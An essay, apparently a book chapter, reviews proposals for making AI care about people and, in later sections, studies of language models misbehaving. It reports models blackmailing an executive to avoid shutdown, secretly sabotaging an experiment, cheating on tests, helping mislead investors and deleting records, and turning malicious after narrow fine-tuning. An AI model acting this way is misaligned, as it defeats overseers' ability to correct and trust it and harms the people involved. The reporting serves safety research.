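LeCun's guardrails are closer to Byrnes's rewards than their names suggest. He describes the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The machine uses a model of the world to predict where each possible course of action would lead, and then picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost of a predicted state *s* has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

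The designers fix the intrinsic cost, *IC*, and learning can't change it. It has the same role as hunger and pain. The other term, *TC*, comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Byrnes's model has a similar division between the steering subsystem and its predictors.

Byrnes wants rewards during learning to give the machine desires that it will carry into new situations. LeCun wants the machine to check its plans against fixed objectives every time it acts, rejecting any plan that violates a guardrail, however attractive it is otherwise. A clear advantage of LeCun's approach is that the machine cannot gradually lose its rules, because learning never changes them. But the machine still has to recognise a violation. Engineers can build the detector for knives and people that "Do not swing a knife near a person" requires, but "Submit to humans" requires a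 way to tell what people want, whose wishes count, and whether the machine talked them into wanting it.

LeCun's paper includes a version of Sympathy Reward. Among the drives that designers might build into a machine, he mentions feeling good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, which would motivate empathy. The machine could satisfy this drive by making people happy, by drugging them, or by fooling whatever part of it detects joy. In a 2023 critique, Byrnes argued that the paper "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems gradually, as they made jet engines reliable. That is plausible for robots whose mistakes people can see and survive, but less so for a machine that can hide its mistakes or prevent people from correcting them.

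Nobody has yet written a reward function and shown that it makes a capable agent kind. Byrnes calls the task unsolved and wants a research field devoted to it. Hinton said in Las Vegas that he did not know how to build the maternal instincts he proposed. Experiments on small simulated agents can test parts of these ideas, but such agents are too simple to flatter their makers or rewrite their detectors. A convincing demonstration would need an agent that could do both but still gave up reward to avoid harming people when it had good reason to think nobody was checking.

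## Artificial bodies, empathy and guilt in simulated agents

Byrnes, Hinton and LeCun would try to make a machine care about people by giving it suitable rewards, instincts or objectives. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that the machine must first be able to come to harm itself. Man has since helped test part of this view on small simulated agents, whose "body" is little more than a number for their remaining energy.

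### Machines with something to lose

An animal stays alive only while its temperature, blood sugar and other internal states remain within certain limits. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis, and Damasio thinks feelings such as hunger and pain arise from it. Robots have no such feelings, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, partly because people keep their wires connected and their current steady, so the robots don't need a signal that something is wrong. Man and Damasio would build robots from soft materials full of sensors. A cut in the skin would then threaten the machine's insides, so it would have to learn to protect itself.

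Self-protection alone would probably make a robot more dangerous, because the robot would pursue survival for its own sake as well as a means to other goals. Man and Damasio reply that such a robot would be safe if it also had empathy, which they call "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". Their case for safety therefore requires this link as well as the robot's own feelings.

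*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which Man and Damasio co-wrote, argues that vulnerability is necessary. Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings or to act sympathetically. The paper argues that this promotes sociopathic behaviour, because it leaves out being moved by what others feel. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable adds that even human sociopaths fear what may happen to themselves, whereas current AI has no pain or death to fear.

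Vulnerability is not enough to produce empathy. Psychopathic people have bodies, get hungry and feel pain, and many of them still don't care when others do. It is harder to say whether empathy requires vulnerability. Some people who cannot feel pain are still distressed by other people's injuries, but they have suffered in other ways.

It is also somewhat unclear what the machine's health should depend on. In Crable's summary, undesired actions would upset the machine's internal balance and good actions would restore it. This is a bodily version of Russell's penalty for the coffee-fetching robot, and the programmers would still have to list the undesired actions. Damasio himself told Crable that he wants an AI to "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", which is more ambitious because it would cover harms that nobody had listed.

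### Reward as the relief of a need

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned homeostasis into a rule for learning agents in 2011. Each internal state has a set point, the value at which the agent functions best. The agent's drive, *D*, measures how far it is from that point, so drive is high when the agent is hungry and close to zero when it has what it needs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give the reward at each step as

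*r*ₜ₊₁ = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The agent gains reward when its drive falls and loses reward when its drive rises. A meal is therefore worth a lot to a starving agent and nothing to one that is already at its set point.

When the reward depends on the change in drive, an agent gains nothing by making itself hungry so that it can enjoy a meal afterwards. Suppose β is 1 and the agent lets its drive rise from 0 to 3 before eating. It loses 3 while getting hungry and gains 3 by eating. It does slightly worse than break even, because learning agents usually discount later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man use, a reward one step later is worth 0.99 times as much, so the agent ends up with −3 + 0.99 × 3 = −0.03. If its drive also depended on somebody else's hunger, it would have no reason to starve that person in order to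 rescue them, whereas an agent with a fixed reward for every act of feeding would.

### Seeing hunger and sharing it

Yoshida and Man based their first experiment on food sharing among capuchin monkeys, which sometimes pass food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. They simulated two agents. The "possessor" has food and at each step either eats or passes food to the "partner", which can only wait. Each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent that gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step, and a hungry one stays hungry until it eats. A run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

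The possessor learned by trial and error under four conditions. In two of them it could observe the partner's energy, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. In two, the partner's drive counted towards its own, which they call affective empathy:

*D* = *D*ₚₒₛₛₑₛₛₒᵣ + *w* × *D*ₚₐᵣₜₙₑᵣ

The coupling weight *w* says how much the partner's need matters compared with the possessor's own. Yoshida and Man set it to 0.5.

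| Condition | Observes the partner's need | Shares the partner's need | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was hungry |

Across 20 training runs per condition, both agents survived for long periods only when the possessor shared the partner's need. Observing that need made help better targeted but did not produce help by itself.

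The numbers in the model explain why. An agent's drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when it is fed and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is hungry. Becoming hungry therefore costs about 2.94. Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor passes its food, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, an expected cost of 0.1 × 2.94. The partner's drive falls by 2.94, which is worth *w* × 2.94 to the possessor. Looking one step ahead, passing pays when

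*w* × 2.94 > 0.1 × 2.94

and so whenever *w* is greater than 0.1. Without coupling *w* is zero, and passing never pays.

On a one-step calculation, a possessor with a weight of 0.5 should share only when it is fed and its partner is not. If both agents are hungry, eating is worth 2.94 to the possessor and passing only 1.47, so it feeds itself first. If both are fed, passing would protect the partner from a 10 per cent risk but expose the possessor to it instead. The possessor counts its own risk twice as heavily, so it doesn't pass.

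The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around an open field and occasionally had accidents that left them unable to move. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an immobile partner, which got it moving again, but agents without coupling did not, even if they could observe the partner's state.

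This is not very surprising, because nothing in the uncoupled possessor's reward depends on the partner, so knowing about the partner's hunger can't give it a reason to help. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always best for a possessor concerned only with its own energy. The partner's starvation ends the run, but that doesn't reduce the possessor's total reward, since a fed agent that keeps eating receives a reward of zero at every step anyway. The experiment mainly confirms that a standard learning algorithm finds the behaviour the reward formula favours. It does not show empathy arising from vulnerability, because Yoshida and Man built in the coupling and chose its strength.

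The formula even counts against the claim that a machine must be vulnerable to help, because in this model the possessor's own hunger works against sharing food. If the possessor had no needs of its own, its drive would be just *w* × *D*ₚₐᵣₜₙₑᵣ, and it would lose nothing by passing food. It would then help a hungry partner at any weight above zero.

### Using oneself to understand others

An agent's own needs might still help it recognise need in others. In the experiments above, the possessor could observe its partner's energy directly. Yoshida and Man then removed this information and gave each agent an "expression" instead, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy, much as a face shows pain. The possessor could observe both its own energy and its own expression, so it learned to infer energy from expression, and then applied this to its partner. Byrnes's proposed circuit for sympathy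 works similarly.

In the row of five squares, coupled possessors that learned to read expressions kept both agents alive for an average of more than 2,100 steps. Without coupling, the average was about 350, although the possessor could read its partner equally well. Coupled possessors whose expression-reader had random, untrained settings still kept both alive for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and have no firm explanation for it, so accurate reading may matter less to the result than they suggest.

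The method also assumes that both agents express hunger in exactly the same way. Two people roughly do, but a machine with a low battery doesn't frown. It could learn little about human faces from experiencing its own needs unless engineers deliberately gave it human-like expressions. Byrnes's alternative, training the machine on videos of people, would not require a body.

Before a machine can read another agent's feelings, it has to work out which things around it are agents. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) suggest in *Artificial Empathy* that the machine could look for things whose behaviour it can predict by imagining itself in their place. They trained one program to collect food on a board of 15 by 15 squares, and another to reach the lower-left edge. A third program started from the food collector's settings and watched the second program and a decoy that moved at random. It saw only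 the board and had no labels for anyone's actions.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the learning program by having it play the edge game itself. In five runs, it soon did far better than a random player and came close to the program it had watched. It must have largely ignored the decoy and inferred the other program's goal. It didn't help that program, because its only task was to infer. In later work, the researchers plan to combine its own aims with those of the agents it observes. Unlike a person, the program it learned from was also built much like it.

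Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked inside a network for signs that it represented its own trouble and another's in the same way. Mirror neurons, which researchers first found in macaques, fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Wyrick trained small networks on a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, hop across rough ground and can run out of energy. A network playing as Frog had to choose between hopping, jumping for flies, leaping ahead and giving energy to Toad. For each artificial neuron *n*, Wyrick measured how much its activity rose when Frog was in distress and how much it rose when Toad was, and took the smaller figure:

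*m*ₙ = min(Δ_Frog, Δ_Toad)

The average of *m* over all the neurons is the network's mirror index. One network, which chose the right move 92 per cent of the time, had four such neurons among the 17 in its first layer. One of them had an average activity of 0.003 when neither character was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was and 0.039 when Toad was.

Wyrick traced these signals and found that the mirror neurons fed strongly into a unit that made Frog leap ahead to save itself. A second unit, which made Frog help, received its input from neurons that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's own. A third unit combined both kinds of signal and also led to helping. So a shared representation of distress did not determine how the network responded.

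The neurons themselves are weak evidence of empathy. The game represents distress by the same digit for both characters, so a neuron that merely detects this digit would count as a mirror neuron. Wyrick also trained the network on about six million game positions labelled with approximately the best move, so it did not discover for itself that helping was worthwhile. In a training run that Wyrick plots, the mirror index peaked early and then fell steadily as the network improved. This fits Byrnes's view, which Millidge disputes, that ordinary learning removes empathy unless something protects it. One small network can't settle their dispute, but it gives no support to the hope that shared representations will last without maintenance.

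### Caring too little or too reliably

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated prediction from concern more cleanly. Active inference is a theory in which an agent acts so as to bring about the observations it prefers while reducing its uncertainty. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Apart from a term for the value of learning about the partner, an agent judges each move by

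(1 − λ) × its own expected payoff + λ × the partner's expected payoff

where λ is its concern for the partner, between 0 and 1.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent whatever λ is, while defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating gives the partner 5 points and is worth 5λ to the agent, while defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ above 0.4 therefore has reason to cooperate whatever it expects the partner to do.

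The simulations agreed closely with this calculation, though the agents chose with some randomness. When λ was zero, pairs of agents never cooperated, even if they were building a detailed model of their partner's habits. When λ was 0.6, both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But an agent with λ at 0.6 also kept cooperating with a selfish partner, and lost by almost 5 points a round. It cooperated even with a partner that always defected, though it predicted the defection almost perfectly.

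The effect of planning further ahead on cooperation depended on the partner. With λ at 0.3, planning two moves ahead instead of one raised an agent's rate of cooperation from 47 to 95 per cent when its partner played tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. When the partner was a similar agent that responded only weakly to its moves, planning ahead slightly reduced cooperation. This resembles Proto and colleagues' finding that intelligence helped people cooperate when their partners could retaliate.

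A swindler or a selfish machine could easily exploit an AI whose concern for people never varied. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust λ to how much its partner seems to care, though they haven't built this. This would protect the agent but also give it a reason to stop caring about people it had judged to be selfish, as the men in Singer's experiment did with the unfair player. A safer design might keep λ fixed and let the agent refuse particular requests, much as a parent can love a son with a gambling habit and still refuse to lend him money. In the simple game, however, the agent can refuse only by defecting.

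### Envy and guilt

The agents so far cared about how well another agent was doing. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind made agents care about the difference between themselves and others in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people in 1999. With two agents, where *r* is an agent's own reward and *q* is the other's, it is

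*U* = *r* − α × max(*q* − *r*, 0) − β × max(*r* − *q*, 0)

The α term penalizes the agent for having less than the other agent, which resembles envy. The β term (unrelated to the scale constant β in homeostatic learning) penalizes it for having more, which resembles guilt. In larger groups, the agent averages the penalties over all the other agents.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns it no reward. Self-interested agents mostly failed to keep the river clean, while agents with guilt did more of the cleaning and the group collected more apples. In Harvest, apples stop growing back wherever agents pick them all. Envy was more useful there, because envious agents punished those that took too much.

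The formula also shows how such motives can go wrong. An agent that has more than its neighbour and gives it one unit loses 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so it shares only if 2β is greater than 1. With a guilt weight (β) of 0.4, it would be uncomfortable about being richer but would give nothing away. Envy is worse, because an agent gains α by destroying one unit of a richer neighbour's goods, although nobody has more than before. A designer worried about harm would therefore leave envy out, as Byrnes would leave out spite. This kind of guilt is also a poor substitute for sympathy, because it disappears when everyone is equally badly off.

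Researchers usually choose such weights by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the weight from human data instead. They used an experiment in which 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness on a scale of 0 to 100. A partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness by an estimated 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had.

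They then used the guilt weight measured in people, 1.118, in the reward of simulated agents that faced similar choices. Whenever an agent chose the lottery and its partner won less than the average prize, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall. These agents chose the safe option in 45.9 per cent of rounds, close to the participants' 48.4 per cent. The rate was 39.8 per cent with a weight of 1, 15 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and 10.1 per cent with no guilt. Mehta and Shah conclude that a weight measured in people makes agents behave more like people.

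The evidence for this is very weak. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −13 to 16. Its p-value is 0.44, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance 44 per cent of the time even if people felt no extra guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not significant and treat the number as a starting assumption. They also trained the agents from only one random seed per weight, and another seed could have changed the ranking of two conditions as close as 39.8 and 45.9 per cent.

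A more basic problem is that the first weight is measured in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the second is measured in payoff lost per unit of shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would presumably have behaved almost selfishly. The match with human behaviour therefore looks like a coincidence.

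It is also unclear whether the agents' caution resembles guilt. Suppose a lottery pays 15 points above or below its average with equal chances. The partner falls short by 15 points half of the time, or 7.5 points on average, so the expected penalty is 1.118 × 7.5, or about 8.4 points. The agent therefore takes the safe payment unless the lottery's average is at least 8.4 points higher. An agent that disliked risk to the same degree but didn't care about its partner would make the same choices. People often choose the safe option with their own money too, so a similar rate of safe choices doesn't show that they and the agents have similar reasons.

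### Wanting enough

Besides a possible basis for empathy, biology offers engineers a way to make machines safer by giving them goals that can be satisfied. Omohundro's chess robot can always use more computing power because no number of wins satisfies its goal. A thirsty animal, however, stops drinking when it has had enough. A machine whose goals worked like thirst would have less reason to take everything within reach.

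Yoshida and Man's row of five squares illustrates how this works. An agent's energy there is a number *s* with a set point of 0, and its drive is *s*². A meal adds 0.1, so eating lowers the drive only if

(*s* + 0.1)² < *s*²

which is true when *s* is below −0.05. Above that level, another meal makes things worse. The agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step, so one meal lasts about 33 steps, and after eating it has no use for more food until the energy runs down. A possessor that shares its partner's drive has the same reason not to overfeed the partner.

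Satiety depends on particular mechanisms, which can fail in people. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, which tells the brain how much energy the body has stored. In 1997 Carl Montague and colleagues described two young cousins who could not make leptin properly and were constantly hungry and severely obese. Leptin injections later greatly reduced such children's appetite. A machine would need a working satiety mechanism for every goal that its designers wanted to limit. Many people stop eating when they are full but have a much less limited appetite for money. Similarly, a robot with a modest appetite for electricity and an unlimited one for chess victories would recharge its battery and then go back to pursuing victories.

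A satiable goal can also create unlimited demands if it extends into the future. Somebody who only wants enough to eat, but wants to be sure of it every day for life, has a reason to fill a barn and then fence it, because each further precaution makes hunger a little less likely. Bostrom's paperclip agent has the same problem. Designers could tell a machine to accept a 95 per cent chance of success, but that would still allow a plan that goes far beyond 95 per cent. They would also need to penalise excess, as *s*² does for food, and decide which kinds of excess to count.

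Empathy can keep an agent from ever being satisfied. The drive of a possessor coupled to one partner reaches its minimum when both have eaten. If a machine were coupled to eight billion people, its drive would be its own need plus a weighted sum of everyone else's, and it would never reach its minimum because somebody would always be hungry. The machine would then have the same reason to gather resources and resist interference as one with an unlimited goal. Limiting its concern to a few people would avoid this but leave everyone else unprotected.

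Designers also have to decide what happens to the sum when an agent dies. Yoshida and Man's simulation ends if either agent starves. If it continued and the dead partner dropped out of the formula, feeding a hungry partner would lower the possessor's drive by 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47, while the partner's death would lower it by 0.5 × 3.00, or 1.50. The possessor would then have a slightly stronger reason to kill its partner than to feed it. Designers could easily correct this by giving death a very high drive, but the example shows that a formula for caring can work well in every situation its designers tested and still contain a fatal mistake.

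In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose found that language models don't always respect such limits, even with clear instructions. They asked models to keep simulated quantities near their targets over many steps. In several cases the models did so for a while, then began pushing one quantity higher and higher. These were short text exercises with models that companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but they suggest that telling a machine to want only enough of something is different from giving it a goal that can be satisfied.

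### Whether vulnerable machines would suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues against building machines that can suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, includes states that are bad for it in that model, and cannot recognize these states as mere representations. People in pain, for example, usually can't regard the pain as just information about tissue damage.

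Man and Damasio's proposal comes close to describing how to build such a being. They want a machine to represent its own condition, to find some conditions bad and, if possible, to feel them. Learning by trial and error would make matters worse, because a learner has to fail many times before it succeeds. Yoshida and Man's agents trained for up to 20 million steps, and many of the early runs ended in starvation. Hardly anyone would claim that such simple programs felt anything, but if engineers trained a conscious machine in the same way and ran thousands of copies, they could cause enormous suffering before the machine helped anybody.

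Coupling would add to the total distress. If two agents fully felt their drives and each had a coupling weight of 0.5, one agent's hunger would cause 3.00 units of distress in that agent and another 1.50 in its partner. A machine coupled to all the patients in a hospital would suffer when any of them did.

One reply is that a machine could have drives without feelings. The formula for homeostatic reward doesn't require consciousness, and a thermostat regulates temperature without feeling anything. Yoshida and Man can give this reply, but it is awkward for Christov-Moore and colleagues. If a machine without feelings can be reliably considerate, real vulnerability is unnecessary. If feelings are required, building a considerate machine means creating something that can suffer. They could answer that protecting people justifies the suffering, but that would require estimating how much there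 would be, and nobody knows how to measure it.

Another suggestion is to build machines that feel only degrees of pleasure, so that an emergency would feel less pleasant than usual but never painful. In a sense, the formula allows this, because reward depends only on changes in drive. Subtracting 10 from every value of *D* turns a "hungry" value of 3 into −7 but leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Changing the numbers is very unlikely to change how the machine feels, however. And because it would behave the same way in either case, its makers could not tell from its behaviour whether it was contented or miserable.

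A more promising approach is to give the machine concern for others without making it share their distress. Albarracin and colleagues' agents have no hunger or pain. Each gives weight to its partner's payoff, and when both give it enough weight, they cooperate almost all the time. This is closer to what Bloom and Singer call compassion than to shared suffering, and it meets Metzinger's objection better than an artificial body would. Designers must still choose the weight and define what counts as good for the other agent. The payoff table defines that good in a prisoner's dilemma, but no such table exists for human welfare.

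## What language models take from human feeling and character

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of what they know from people, unlike Yoshida and Man's simulated agents, which learned to share food without learning anything about people. These models can write software, discuss medicine and plan a budget, which makes them the nearest existing thing to human-like general intelligence. They resemble humans in their behaviour, but they don't learn the way the brain does, and nobody gave them hunger, pain or an innate reward for kindness.

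Companies train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and learns to predict what comes next. This takes some grasp of feelings, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In post-training, the company teaches the network to write the replies of one character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) compares the network to a novelist and the assistant to one of the novel's characters. No company can decide in advance what the assistant should do in every situation, so the network fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

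Training on human writing might solve Byrnes's problem, because a network could absorb human decency along with human knowledge, and nobody would have to write a reward function for sympathy. Human writing is full of apologies, kept promises and reasons for not hurting people. But it is also full of swindlers, torturers and murderous robots, and predicting a villain's next line takes the same skill as predicting a nurse's. Post-training may only teach the network to play a decent character, which it could stop doing under pressure.

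### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that way. They then recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories. At any moment this activity is a long list of numbers. If *m* is the average list for one emotion and *M* is the average across all the emotions, the vector for that emotion is

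*v* = *m* − *M*

Subtracting *M* removes whatever all the stories had in common. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in unemotional text.

The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote that his dog had died that morning, the "sad" vector became active. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the vectors' activity changed with the dose, even when the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

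To find out whether the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers "steered" the model by adding a vector to its activity while it worked:

*h*′ = *h* + *s* × *R* × *u*

Here *h* is the original activity, *u* is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, and *R* is the usual size of the activity in that part of the network. The strength, *s*, sets the size of the push. At 0.05 the push is 5 per cent of *R*, and a negative value weakens the emotion.

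Steering changed which activities the model chose. The researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of comparisons after the rise and 15 per cent after the fall.

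The network already had similar preferences before post-training, though it was less averse to harmful tasks. So it probably learned most of its likes and dislikes from human text, but Anthropic had to add some of its reluctance to do harm.

More warmth did not make the model safer. In one test message, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally answered that people remember coincidences and forget misses. Strengthening the "loving" vector made it praise the user's gift and encourage the delusion, while weakening the vector made it disagree more bluntly. Human friends make the same mistake when they are unwilling to contradict someone they like. The praise also resembles the flattery Byrnes expects from a machine that wants approval.

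Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not show whether the model feels anything. Claude has no bodily reactions such as a racing heart, so on Thagard and Aubie's theory it could have at most the judgement half of an emotion. Its emotions may also not last, because the vectors seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a grieving person is still sad after reading a joke. The same vectors represent the feelings of the user, of a fictional character and of the assistant, with no sign that the assistant's feelings count as the model's own.

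### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, in which each model controlled a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody told it to do anything harmful. According to Fortune, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In versions of the scenario that the researchers had adapted, the rates were 12 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 per cent for its o4-mini, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*.

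In other scenarios, a model's instructions conflicted with its employer's new strategy, and it could, for example, leak secret files to a competitor. In a deliberately extreme scenario, models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The Decoder notes that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports their caveat that a model in a real office would have many other options, such as arguing its case. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. By contrast, Perry's reanalysis of Milgram's experiment found that people who believed the shocks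 were real were less likely to keep giving them.

A frightened person who knew someone's secret might also resort to blackmail, though probably fewer than 96 per cent of office workers would. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether something like fear caused the blackmail by steering an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar scenario, at a strength of 0.05.

| Change to the model | Runs with blackmail |
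|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so bad moods in general did not cause it. Strengthening "angry" a great deal made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then justified its threats coolly and expressed few moral doubts. This resembles the theory that psychopaths do harm because they lack fear.

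In Blair's theory, a victim's distress makes a human attacker draw back. The model's "desperate" vector became especially active when it read the executive's plea to keep his affair secret, but blackmail became more likely when the researchers strengthened that vector. They strengthened it throughout the scenario, so the experiment can't separate the executive's desperation from the assistant's. Still, a representation of his distress clearly wasn't enough to make the model leave him alone.

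Steering also changed how often the model cheated. On programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, it cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they strongly increased it. In one example, the steered model exploited a flaw in the tests while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone who read only the reasoning would have had no warning.

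### Why later models stopped, and what they did instead

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* states that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests. The company traces the original behaviour mainly to pretraining. A small version of its post-training hardly reduced the rate of bad behaviour, which suggests that post-training had failed to remove a tendency the network already had. Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, in a statement quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*.

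If that is right, the models were copying fictional robots more than real people. Anthropic has some evidence for this. In one experiment, training on descriptions of Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. But such stories might improve a model's conduct whatever caused the problem. The "desperate" vector also came from stories about many kinds of characters, so desperate humans probably contributed too.

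The company had less success with examples of good behaviour alone. It trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests, and the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A set of examples 28 times smaller did as well, although it showed an AI advising users on ethical dilemmas rather than facing temptation itself.

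A model can get a perfect score on a well-known test because it recognises the test. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial temptations, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies. Every model refused to leak the files, and most of the unclear results in the blackmail scenario were refusals cut off by a length limit. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

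Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new cases of misalignment. In one simulation, an AI company was about to train away a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the AI agent running the experiment had already objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in another 8. Many other models interfered openly, but only one other model hid what it had done, in a single run. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers had tailored the scenario partly to Gemini, and Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

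In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors. It sent the investors a figure that his lawyer had not approved, left a $35,000 payment to him out of its explanation, and deleted the payment from the accounts at his request. It refused only when he asked for false board minutes. In a different run, it warned the investors although he had told it to stop.

These failures look more human than the blackmail does. GPT-5.5 went along with a series of small requests, much as Milgram's participants moved up one switch at a time. Gemini behaved like an employee who believes a project is wrong and secretly sabotages it. Its stated reason was concern for another model, so giving it more sympathy might have made the sabotage more likely. Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal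 attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code.

### When narrow training spreads

Developers can also make a model behave badly by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and said that AI should enslave humans. Roshni Lulla, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, told Crable about a model that learned a few wrong trivia answers, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, and then made racist remarks and talked about killing people.

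People don't go wrong like this. A programmer who learns to write unsafe code doesn't start praising slavery, and a child who gets capital cities wrong doesn't become a racist. But someone who reads about a programmer secretly sabotaging his customers will think badly of his character in general, and wouldn't be surprised if he were also cruel to his wife. A network trained to predict text may generalize in the same way about the assistant whose lines it writes, and then produce other lines that fit a bad character.

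A comparison by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. In some training examples, the user asked for the unsafe code for a computer security class, so writing it no longer suggested a bad character. Models trained on these examples learned to write the same code without turning malicious.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the narrow training draws on something already in the network. A model's internal activity on a question before the training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The training also changed the network's activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated questions. The researchers tried different training schedules to teach only the narrow task, but no run that succeeded in teaching it did less damage to the model's general conduct.

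Cheating can spread in the same way. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research code. This is somewhat closer to human experience, since people who get away with small frauds may come to think of themselves as cheats, though few embezzlers start helping strangers commit unrelated crimes.

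### Dark personalities

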